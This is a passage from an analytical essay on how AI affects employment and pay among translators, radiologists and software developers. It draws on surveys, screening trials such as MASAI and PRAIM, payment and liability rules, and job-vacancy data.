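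Rates have fallen by at least this much for some translators. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one translator of legal, financial and academic texts reports a cut of about 50% per word. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, saw one agency's rate fall from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. In China, the usual rate has fallen from 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters to 150 to 200, according to *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an account of four translators on the business site 虎嗅网. The older figures come from high-end work, so they may exaggerate the fall, but agencies now also offer simple jobs at 30 or 40 yuan.

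The claim that the work goes twice as fast is disputed. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading the original and the machine's version side by side, which he called two or three times harder than translating. Post-editors can always go faster by checking less, and because agencies pay by the word, careful post-editors earn less per hour than careless ones until a client notices the difference.

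As with the inventory clerks described earlier, the machine has taken over the expert part of the job. It now makes the first attempt at deciding how to express a meaning in another language. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and less skilled people are taking it up. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, we would then expect lower pay and more jobs, but only if customers buy much more translation as the price falls.

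### What happened to the jobs

*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)* provided the first clear test, using records from a large freelancing platform to study Google's switch to neural translation in 2016. Google did not introduce the new system for every language at once, so the languages it left out serve as a comparison. The paper reports a considerable drop in translation jobs for the languages the new system covered, with a larger effect on standardised texts than on creative ones.

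Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, studied translators and interpreters in 695 local labour markets covering the United States. They compared how widely people in each market used Google Translate after the phone app arrived in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. To check that the app was the cause, they used an instrument, as the study of German firms did, and ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

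Roughly 28,000 fewer translator jobs are estimated to have appeared between 2010 and 2023 than would have without machine translation. Most of these jobs were never created. An employer who would have hired a second translator did not, and the first may not have noticed. Areas that relied more on machine translation also advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, so the loss affected bilingual staff in other occupations.

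Bureau Works' *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators*, from a company that sells translation services, objects that the study measures interest in Google Translate through internet searches. It argues that large companies buy most translation through long-term contracts with suppliers, which searches by the public do not reflect. This gives some reason to doubt the exact figure, but it does not explain why translators' employment grew more slowly in the places where searches rose most. Immigrants probably search for a translation app more than other people do, and they also create work for interpreters, which would tend to hide a loss of jobs. A more serious limit is that American firms can send text to freelancers abroad, whose lost work does not show up in American labour market data.

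*Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, seems to point the other way. It used online job advertisements from ten countries and, according to Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, found no reduction in demand for language professionals between 2015 and 2019. The two findings are compatible, because vacancies can hold steady in a market that would otherwise have grown, and freelancers, who do much of the written work, seldom find it through job advertisements. The period studied also ended three years before ChatGPT.

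In June 2024, Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) could reasonably ask why the predicted job losses had not arrived. The Financial Times has since reported that employment growth among American translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010, and that their employment has fallen markedly in the last five years. Their share of all American jobs is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time.

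These data leave out freelancers, whose position looks worse. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. In an early sign of this, a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and translators, found that 36% of translators had already lost work to generative AI and 43% had lost income (The Next Web, *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI*, 2024).

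*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of members of Quebec's professional association, held in November and December 2025. Respondents commonly complained of lost work and of clients who insisted on AI tools. Asked whether AI was making them think of leaving the profession, 29.4% of 197 respondents said yes and another 17.8% were undecided. Only 175 of roughly 2,750 members completed the survey, nearly half of the respondents had more than 20 years' experience, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey is better evidence of how established translators feel than of how many jobs have been lost.

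Newcomers have fared worse than these veterans in at least one respect, as they have fewer ways to gain experience. The Chinese translators say that clients choose only people with years of experience, while the cheap, simple jobs on which beginners used to gain it have gone to machines or pay almost nothing. In Quebec, Bowker and Rodrigues asked whether AI had changed translators' willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 in a position to do so, 13 were no longer willing, ten were less willing and seven were more willing.

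### Why more translated text did not mean more translators

Machines have made translation far cheaper and available to far more people, so the amount of translated text has surely grown enormously. Yet the American translation industry's revenue rose only from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to Frey. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same years, so revenue fell by roughly 6% in real terms.

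Part of the reason is that most of the new text would never have been worth paying a translator for. Suppose a hotel has 500 guest reviews of 50 words each. Translating them into one language at 20 cents a word would cost $5,000, and no hotel would pay that. A machine does it for almost nothing, so the hotel has the reviews translated into ten languages, which adds 250,000 words of translated text. In Bessen's terms, demand responded strongly to the lower price, but translators got none of the additional work.

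Machines also took a share of the work that people used to do. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”* (樊, 2026) summarises a 2026 report on China's translation industry, as described in a conference speech. According to the report, machines alone complete almost 30% of companies' translation tasks, and about 40% go through post-editing. If people still translate the remaining 30% from scratch, and post-editing takes half as long as translating from scratch, tasks that once took people 100 hours now take 50, with 30 spent translating and 20 post-editing. The volume of text would have to double to keep them all busy. If the shares moved to 60% machine only, 30% post-editing and 10% from scratch, the same tasks would take 25 hours, and the volume would have to reach four times its original level.

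The second set of shares is invented, but actual shares are moving in that direction. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the post-editor because they are satisfied with the machine's output. Post-editing may last only as long as clients find enough mistakes to justify paying for a check, and then give way to full automation.

Agencies also make demand less responsive to cuts in translators' rates. If a translator's pay makes up half of what the client is charged, halving the rate lowers the client's price by a quarter at most. For volume to double, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.4. If the agency keeps the saving, the client's price stays the same and no additional orders follow, even though the translator is paid less.

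Marco Trombetti, who runs the translation company Translated, argued in 2024 that machine translation creates work for people. Trombetti said that customers who use it on a large scale also spend more on human translation, because it opens markets they could not reach before and some of the new business needs professional quality. That may be true of those customers, but companies that adopt machine translation widely are often expanding abroad and would probably have spent more on translators anyway. Trombetti also sells machine translation, and the fall in American translators' employment since then suggests that extra spending by such customers has not made up for lower spending by others.

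The output of China's translation industry shrank in 2025 while the number of practitioners grew by 0.9%, to about 6.87 million, so the average practitioner brought in less. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, warned in a speech against too much pessimism because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. If those companies were counted, the industry as a whole might still be growing. That would be little comfort to translators, since customers now spend the missing money on software.

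A legal requirement for translated text doesn't necessarily protect translators' jobs. Canada's government needs documents in both official languages, whatever they cost. But Bowker and Rodrigues report that its Translation Bureau, the main employer of Canadian translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

### Specialists and interpreters

Translators who are still doing well tend to work where mistakes have serious consequences. Anna, who founded one of the Chinese companies, focused on medical work. Her company's income halved when the pandemic stopped conferences, but it has recovered to 600,000 or 700,000 yuan a year, close to its earlier level. A full day of high-end interpreting for a direct client now brings in up to 8,000 yuan, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Peng says that no reputable publisher prints unedited machine translation and that Chinese buyers still need in-person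 interpreting most.

In legal translation, a formal requirement can protect workers from automation. The blog Chemjobber (2023) quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee on a translator named Leon. Some of Leon's documents go to courts and agencies that require an expert human to sign them off, and the work also calls for knowledge of legal systems on both sides of the Atlantic. Signing off is a reserved task, so a person stays involved whether or not such experts are scarce. The requirement has not made the work lucrative, since translators' wages had stagnated for about ten years by 2023.

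Specialists can also weaken their own position by giving the difficult part of their work to a machine. In *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities*, Mao and Zheng (2026) interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 who used generative AI. Heavy reliance on it harmed their sense of professional identity, measured by job satisfaction, recognition and status, and the harm was greatest in tasks that demanded expertise. The study measured translators' feelings about their work, not their earnings, but its findings match the complaints about post-editing.

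Interpreters have kept their jobs in greater numbers, but some now have worse working conditions. LanguageLine Solutions, an American company, supplies interpreters by telephone and video to hospitals, insurers and courts. In NPR's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), LanguageLine interpreters say they used to have a minute or two between calls and now have a mandatory 15 seconds. If calls last ten minutes, cutting the gap from 90 seconds to 15 lets each interpreter take about 12% more calls, so the company can handle more calls without hiring anyone. One former interpreter described losing focus and making mistakes.

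*Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports similar complaints of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout at the same company. If interpreters there were as hard to replace as employers in the field often claim, they should have been able to refuse such schedules. Either they are less scarce than employers claim, or scarcity gives them less bargaining power than the first view supposes. Machines are also beginning to replace some interpreting. 虎嗅网 reports that cheap AI subtitles have taken over small and medium-sized events in China and reduced interpreting orders by at least a fifth.

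Translators are usually advised to specialise, and in Quebec this was among the most popular strategies for staying in the profession. It works for an individual but may not work for the whole occupation. Suppose a region has 1,000 translators, and 100 of them specialise in medicine and law and have as much work as they can handle. If 200 generalists retrain, three times as many specialists share the same work. Their rates fall unless demand for medical and legal translation grows just as quickly, and the other 700 generalists still compete with machine translation.

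## Radiology: whether the shortage or the required signature protects the jobs

Radiologists are scarce, and many countries also require a doctor to make the final reading of a scan. Either fact could explain why radiologists' jobs have survived a decade of AI.

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the same tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Those ten years have passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10%. As noted earlier, their average pay has climbed to $571,000 and many posts stay open for more than 60 days. In 2025 Hinton said the forecast had been about image analysis only. On that reading it was much closer to the truth, at least for mammograms.

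American radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in about 2021 or 2022, while the number of scans was rising.

### Why radiologists are scarce

Radiology caseloads in the United States rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while the number of radiologists grew about 1% a year, or 7% in total. If the 25% refers to all scans, each radiologist had about 17% more scans to read.

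Ageing explains part of the rise. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else, and that the large baby boom generation is now passing 65. Emergency and primary care doctors also order scans to reduce their own risk of being sued, and an emergency doctor without time for a full examination may order a scan instead.

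Financial incentives also matter. A study of 24.2 million visits by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans, found that the odds of a scan were 188% higher when the ordering doctor interpreted it than when a radiologist did (Imaging Technology News, *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging*, 2026). If 10% of visits led to a scan when a radiologist did the reading, about 24% would when the ordering doctor did. Some of the difference may come from specialists whose patients need more scans, and the institute behind the study has ties to the radiologists' professional college. Still, the result suggests that if AI let more doctors read their own scans, the number of scans could grow a lot without creating work for radiologists.

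The supply of radiologists responds slowly to the shortage. Radiology is one of the most competitive specialties in American medicine, so the number of training places seems to limit supply. Radiology Business reported in April 2026 that the supply of new radiologists was barely keeping pace with population growth. Tonie Reincke, a Texas radiologist, worries that talk of AI replacing the profession could deter students and worsen the shortage.

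### What AI does in a radiologist's day

Reading scans takes up about half of a British radiologist's time, according to the College's census. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. AI is used far more in some of these tasks than in others.

| Task | What AI does now | What is left to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which scan to read first | Flags CT scans that show signs of an emergency | Reading every scan |
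| Finding abnormalities | Marks suspicious areas on X-rays and mammograms | Deciding which marks are real |
| Writing the report | Drafts the conclusions, and in newer tools the whole text for a chest X-ray | Correcting and signing |
| Giving the final reading | May clear some normal chest X-rays and mammograms alone in the European Union | Every other scan |
| Advising doctors and monitoring patients | Very little | Almost everything |
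| Procedures guided by scans | Very little | Almost everything |

Regulators keep approving tools for the first two tasks. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). About 25 AI products for radiology were on the American market in 2016, and the FDA approved 253 more in the last year.

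Report writing is the next task companies are trying to automate. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers an Aidoc tool that analyses a chest X-ray and drafts the report. The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a product but does not permit its sale. A second company received the same designation in November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In both cases the software writes a draft for a doctor to check.

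A radiologist who checks draft reports may need far less time per scan. Suppose a chest X-ray takes three minutes to read and report, but only one minute to check and sign when a draft is ready. Even if a doctor must sign every report, hospitals would then need a third of the radiologist time for the same number of X-rays. The total time needed would fall unless the number of X-rays tripled.

### Demand, performance, payment and liability

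Growing demand has so far absorbed the gains from AI. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, says its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by writing the conclusions of their reports. Saving an hour of a ten-hour shift raises output by about 11%, less than the 17% rise in scans per radiologist since 2018.

Larger productivity gains would outpace growth in demand. If AI halved the time spent reading and reporting, a radiologist who spends 48% of the week on that work would save 24% of the week and could handle 32% more work. At recent American growth rates, scans per radiologist rise by about 2.3% a year, so demand would take about 12 years to catch up. If the tools arrived within five years, the existing backlog would have to absorb the rest. Britain's backlog could do so if hospitals had money for the missing posts, because the College's estimated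 shortfall leaves room for a 48% rise in output per radiologist. The shortage itself, and not only growing demand, would then protect jobs.

The tools have often performed worse in practice than in tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes studies in which AI and radiologists read the same collections of mammograms. AI scored 0.87 at telling cancers from healthy breasts and radiologists scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared AI with the original readings of mammograms from ordinary screening, it performed about as well as the radiologists.

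False alarms use up much of the time that AI might save. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check which detections are true. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and is optimistic about AI, told Issue Number One that it makes the job harder by forcing more decisions every day. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said their accuracy met expectations.

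The tools' weak performance protects radiologists only until the tools improve, and it would protect them just as well if hospitals had plenty of staff. Payment rules could protect them for longer, and that protection doesn't depend on a shortage either. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed doctor performs the final reading. Suppose Medicare pays $50 for a reading and software could do it for $2. A hospital that used the software alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the $50.

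Medicare has begun to pay for some AI in addition to the doctor. According to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026), hospitals can claim an extra payment when they use an Aidoc tool to sort eligible inpatients' CT scans by urgency. Medicare therefore pays hospitals more for adding AI to a radiologist's work, but gives them no reading fee if they remove the radiologist.

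Liability has a similar effect. More than 38% of American radiologists have faced a malpractice suit. In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Rishi Seth argues that makers of AI tools disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so it is unclear who answers for a missed tumour if no radiologist reads the scan. He adds that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs, so hospitals have little to gain from taking that risk. Seth is a radiologist but also an executive at Rad AI, which sells tools for radiologists, so the argument suits the company's business. The uncertainty could also end without any change in the software if a manufacturer accepted liability for a fee, as insurers do now for doctors. Hospitals would then compare that fee with a radiologist's pay.

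### Breast screening with fewer human readings

Breast screening is the best test of what happens when a rule requiring human readers loosens. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a further discussion settles disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study known as PRAIM, notes that Germany requires this too and that programmes are short of radiologists. About 97% of mammograms are normal, so most second readings confirm that nothing is there. If a programme lets AI take over some readings, the rule loosens for that work while the shortage remains.

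The strongest evidence on safety comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with final results in January 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones.

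The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if it did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed, but the trial does not prove that it reduces interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

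Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 116,000 readings per 100,000 examinations with AI and 207,000 without it, so AI saved about 91,000. The figure without AI is more than two readings per examination, presumably because some mammograms needed further discussion.

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, has used AI in its routine breast cancer screening since November 2021 (Vejborg 2026, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). When AI scores a mammogram as low risk, it acts as first reader and one radiologist acts as second. Two radiologists read all the others. If AI and the radiologist disagree, radiologists decide. In the first 11 months, AI was first reader for 66.9% of women, which saved about a third of radiologists' readings.

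*Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) reported that the share of women whose cancer was found at screening rose from 0.70% to 0.82% after AI was introduced. The study compared the periods before and after, so other differences could have contributed. Many women had waited longer than usual since their last screening, which gives cancers more time to grow. But longer waits probably do not explain the whole rise, because detection also rose among women who had waited equally long.

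The effect on jobs depends on how long each reading takes. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated this effect for Norway's national programme, where the median reading lasts 25 seconds. Assuming a generous minute per reading and 1,260 working hours per year, they found that radiologists spent 6.5 person-years on all screen readings in 2024. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years out of 70.7 posts, or less than 5% of the work. These radiologists spend most of their time on other tasks, such as examining women with symptoms.

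A small rise in recalls could cancel even that saving. When a programme recalls a woman for more tests, a radiologist spends about an hour on her, as long as 60 readings take. Removing one reader from 100,000 examinations saves 100,000 minutes, which 1,667 extra recalls would use up. That would be a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the recall rate, which is 3.2% in Norway.

The table applies the same two figures, a minute per reading and an hour per recall, to other arrangements. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, summarises the interim analysis that gives the Swedish recall rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* covers the study behind the fourth arrangement, in which no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. The last arrangement comes from a Danish simulation with 114,421 past examinations,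 in which researchers set AI to find as many cancers as radiologists did.

| Arrangement, per 100,000 examinations | Readings saved | Hours saved on reading | Change in recalls | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark: AI replaces one reader for low-risk women | 67,000 | 1,100 | 630 fewer | 1,700 |
| MASAI: one radiologist for low-risk women, two for the rest | 91,000 | 1,500 | 200 more | 1,300 |
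| Norwegian estimate: AI replaces one reader for everyone | 100,000 | 1,700 | none assumed | 1,700 |
| AI alone clears low-risk women, two radiologists read the rest | 127,000 | 2,100 | 700 more | 1,400 |
| Danish simulation: AI alone reads everything | 200,000 | 3,300 | 3,200 more | under 100 |

The programmes differ in their recall rates and in the women they screen, so small differences between rows mean little. But the number of readings saved is clearly a poor guide to the radiologist time saved. In the simulation, AI alone raised 5,825 false alarms, compared with 2,107 for radiologists, and the extra recalls took up nearly all the time it saved on reading. The software was an old version, and newer ones may raise fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, describes a Swedish trial in which AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists.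 The review takes this to show that AI alone was no worse at detection, but detection rates alone don't establish how much work would remain.

Who gets the time AI saves matters more for jobs than exactly how much it saves. Healthcare in Europe's *One AI, one radiologist* reports that radiologists at Capio Sankt Görans Hospital in Stockholm had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog, and could stop when the hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, Lauritzen likewise says that AI frees radiologists for high-risk screenings and for patients who need follow-up.

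The first view predicts this result. The saving was small, other work was waiting, and the tool improved working hours without removing posts. But the support is weak, because saving less than 5% of breast radiologists' work would hardly threaten jobs even in a fully staffed department. None of these studies tracked the number of radiologists employed.

### The claim that hospitals could replace radiologists now

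In American screening one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so if AI cleared the low-risk ones, nobody would read them. On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's eleven public hospitals, told a panel that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* reports that Katz wanted AI to do the first reading and radiologists to check only the abnormal results. He expected "major savings" because radiologists had become more expensive as demand for imaging rose.

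Two other hospital heads on the panel agreed. Sandra Scott, whose Brooklyn hospital has little money to spare, called the idea a "game-changer". David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that when its AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The union of doctors in Katz's own hospitals, Doctors Council (2026), asked managers "to value healers over algorithms". AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, an article on a nursing website, reports that Stanford researchers found AI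 tools can invent diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed.

Hospital heads pay radiologists, and radiologists want to keep their work, so both have an interest in the answer. Danish data provide a more neutral check on the claim about normal mammograms. Between November 2021 and December 2022, AI scored 53,438 women as low risk, and a radiologist read all their mammograms anyway. The radiologists recalled 215 of these women and found 14 cancers, or 2.6 per 10,000, which is close to Lubarsky's figure. The count excludes cancers that both AI and the radiologist missed, so the true number is higher, but letting AI work alone would not have changed the outcome for the women whose cancers both missed.

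If each reading took a minute and each recall an hour, radiologists spent about 1,100 hours on the low-risk group, or 79 hours for each cancer they found. They spent roughly four hours per cancer in the other group, where two radiologists read each mammogram. A health service with plenty of radiologists might well spend the 79 hours, since each cancer matters to the woman who has it. One that is short of radiologists has to weigh the time they spend reading normal mammograms against the needs of patients with symptoms who are waiting. A shortage therefore gives managers and governments a reason to drop the requirement that protects radiologists' jobs.

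Katz's claim looks plausible for low-risk mammograms, but it does not extend to "a great deal of radiologists". Most mammography tools detect only breast cancer. An abdominal CT scan may show disease in any of several organs, and Seth points out that most radiology AI detects a single finding on a single type of scan. Seth concedes that general models that work with both images and text show promise and will probably take over more of the interpretation. Changing New York's rules would also not be enough for Katz, because Medicare and Medicaid, which cover many public hospital patients, would still pay only for a doctor's final reading.

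Katz's plan would also change hospitals' liability. If three in 10,000 cleared women had cancer and each missed cancer cost the hospital $500,000, the expected cost would be $150 per cleared mammogram, probably far more than the reading costs. But radiologists miss cancers too, and ordinary double reading in MASAI missed about a quarter of them, counting those that appeared later. Switching to AI would raise a hospital's liability costs only if AI missed more cancers or courts treated its mistakes more harshly than a doctor's.

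### Where software may already read alone

The EU already allows AI to handle some scans without a radiologist. In 2022 its regulators cleared ChestLink, which reports on some chest X-rays by itself (The Verge, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first EU certificate for AI that closes breast screening cases alone. The certificate covers only mammograms from organised screening that the software classes as clearly normal. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others.

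The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the PRAIM study, which Vara presents as the basis for the certificate, neither tested the AI working alone nor randomly assigned patients. The study covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, but radiologists read every mammogram and decided each time whether to use AI.

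Vara also monitors each site and returns it to full human reading if cancer detection or recall rates move outside set limits. The certificate does not oblige any programme to use the new mode, and some national guidelines forbid it. Vara itself does not expect programmes to switch immediately. Michael Yao and Allison Chae's commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which AI cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Yao and Chae write that pressure on programmes is growing as more age groups become eligible for screening while radiologists remain scarce.

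American regulators have been more cautious. In 2020 two radiology societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, arguing that safe systems were "a long way off" (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). One of them, the American College of Radiology, reported in a 2026 notice on decision support in general that FDA guidance from January 2026 keeps software that analyses scans to recommend a diagnosis under the agency's oversight. In December the College launched a scheme to accredit hospitals' management and monitoring of AI, with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The profession is thus helping to set the conditions under which AI enters its work, which most translators never could.

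### What a change in the rules would reveal

As long as a doctor must sign, researchers cannot tell from the data how much of the protection comes from the shortage, because hospitals have to employ someone to do the final reading whether or not they are short of radiologists. Removing the requirement for one type of scan would let researchers separate the effect of the shortage from that of the signature.

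Suppose a country let AI sign off all normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If hospitals with long waiting lists kept their radiologists and moved them to CT scans, while fully staffed hospitals cut posts or stopped recruiting, the shortage would have been protecting jobs. If both kinds of hospital cut posts, the required signature would have been the main protection. If neither did, growing demand or the other tasks in a radiologist's day would better explain why the jobs survived. On the second view, hospitals with empty posts would instead automate first and later cut the staff they have.

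Breast screening is too small a part of the work to settle this. In Norway, screen reading takes up only 9% of breast radiologists' time, so ordinary changes in recruitment could hide the effect of removing it. Studying chest X-rays and emergency CT scans would give a clearer answer. Researchers would also have to count temporary doctors and outside reporting firms, because British hospitals spend heavily on both and could cut that spending long before they dismissed any of their own staff.

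The order in which countries change their rules could also mislead researchers. Governments with the worst shortages have the strongest reason to let AI read scans alone, but job losses there would probably be small at first because radiologists could turn to the largest backlogs. A country with enough radiologists that adopted the same rule and software a few years later could lose many more jobs.

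## Software engineering: whether growth in demand protects junior staff too

Most software does not need a qualified person's signature, so firms can let AI write as much of their code as they like. Software engineers have nothing like the payment rules that keep radiologists reading scans. If their jobs survive, the reason must be strong demand, a shortage of engineers or the limits of the tools. The number of American software developers has grown since AI became able to write code, but beginners have found it much harder to get hired.

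Employers have complained of a shortage for decades. Computer occupations drew the loudest complaints in the 1990s but still failed Veneri's tests for a shortage. In 2013 Code.org, a non-profit that campaigns for computing lessons in schools, forecast that the United States would have 1.4 million computing jobs to fill by 2020 but only 400,000 computer science students. The number of jobs did grow, but employers filled many of them with people the forecast had left out, who had studied other subjects or trained abroad. The evidence for growing demand is much stronger than the evidence for a shortage.

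### Why the number of developers has grown

Bessen counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Real software output per developer has also grown faster, by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022. Bessen says three years of data can only be suggestive, but the faster growth is consistent with case studies in which AI raised developers' output by 30%, 50% or more.

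Jobs grew anyway because total output grew faster than output per developer. Bessen puts output growth at about 9.3% a year but doesn't say which years that covers, so it is risky to compare it with the recent 6.0% growth in output per developer. If output had grown by 9.3% a year since 2022, the number of developers would have risen by about 3.1% a year, or some 220,000 in all, which is about half the actual increase. Output would have had to grow by nearly 12% a year to explain the whole increase. The 9.3% therefore probably covers the whole period since 2003, during which output per developer grew by about 4.3% a year.

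Those long-run figures also give a rough estimate of the price elasticity of demand. Output grew 9.3% for every 4.3% rise in productivity, which would imply an elasticity of about 2.1 if falling prices alone had driven sales. Employment holds steady at an elasticity of 1. But people also bought smartphones and businesses moved online, which would have raised software sales at any price. If such changes account for half of the growth, the elasticity is only about 1.1, and a small drop in it would stop job growth.

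Bessen's optimism also depends on people still having to design new products and check that the software does what the design requires. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, are similarly confident, and they chose software as a test case because AI's abilities are most advanced there. Neither argument relies on a shortage. Firms may have wanted some of the new software for years and had nobody to write it, but that software is hard to separate from what they want only because it has become cheap.

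### Programmers and developers in official statistics

American statistics treat "computer programmers" and "software developers" as separate occupations. In the official descriptions, programmers mainly write and test code, while developers design software and meet clients. Employment of programmers has been declining for decades while employment of developers has grown, so reports of falling programmer numbers and record developer numbers can both be accurate.

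Part of the difference comes from job titles. If a firm renames its ten programmers "developers", the statistics show ten fewer programmers and ten more developers, although nobody's work has changed. Programmers are also a much smaller group. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, found that they made up 0.29% of American employment in 2022, compared with 1.37% for developers. That suggests there were roughly 450,000 programmers. A fall of a quarter would be fewer than 120,000 jobs, under a third of the number developers gained.

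Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, avoid the problem by studying all occupations in which programming is an important skill. Changing a worker's title from programmer to developer does not change the size of this group. Employment in the group has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. In a group of 2.5 million, that would mean about 75,000 fewer new jobs each year.

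They also checked whether coders worked in industries that were slowing down, by calculating how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. For example, an industry with 1,000 staff, 100 of them coders, would need 110 coders after growing to 1,100. If it has only 104, something other than the industry's growth explains the missing six. Slowing industries accounted for some of the shortfall, but a substantial part was specific to coders. The method cannot show that AI was responsible, because any other shock that hit coders in every industry at about the same time would have the same effect.

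### Vacancies for beginners

The totals combine people with twenty years' experience and people in their first job. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, separated junior from senior jobs using a collection of nearly all American online job advertisements. They classed a developer job as junior if it asked for three years' experience or less, and as senior if it asked for four or more. They compared the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after.

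Senior and junior vacancies both fell because the whole industry was cutting back, but junior vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. For example, if senior vacancies drop from 1,000 to 700 and junior ones from 1,000 to 600, the relative fall is 14%.

A general reluctance to hire beginners could have produced the same result, so Westby and colleagues added two comparison groups. Junior developer vacancies fell 11% to 13% more, relative to senior posts, than junior vacancies in other computing occupations. The balance between junior and senior posts showed no clear change for mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay to developers but do more hands-on work.

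These estimates are not fully consistent. Junior vacancies in the other computing occupations also fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. Adding the further drop in software gives a total fall of about 25% in software, far more than the 14% in the simpler comparison. The direction of the effect is therefore clearer than its size, and some of the decline was not specific to software.

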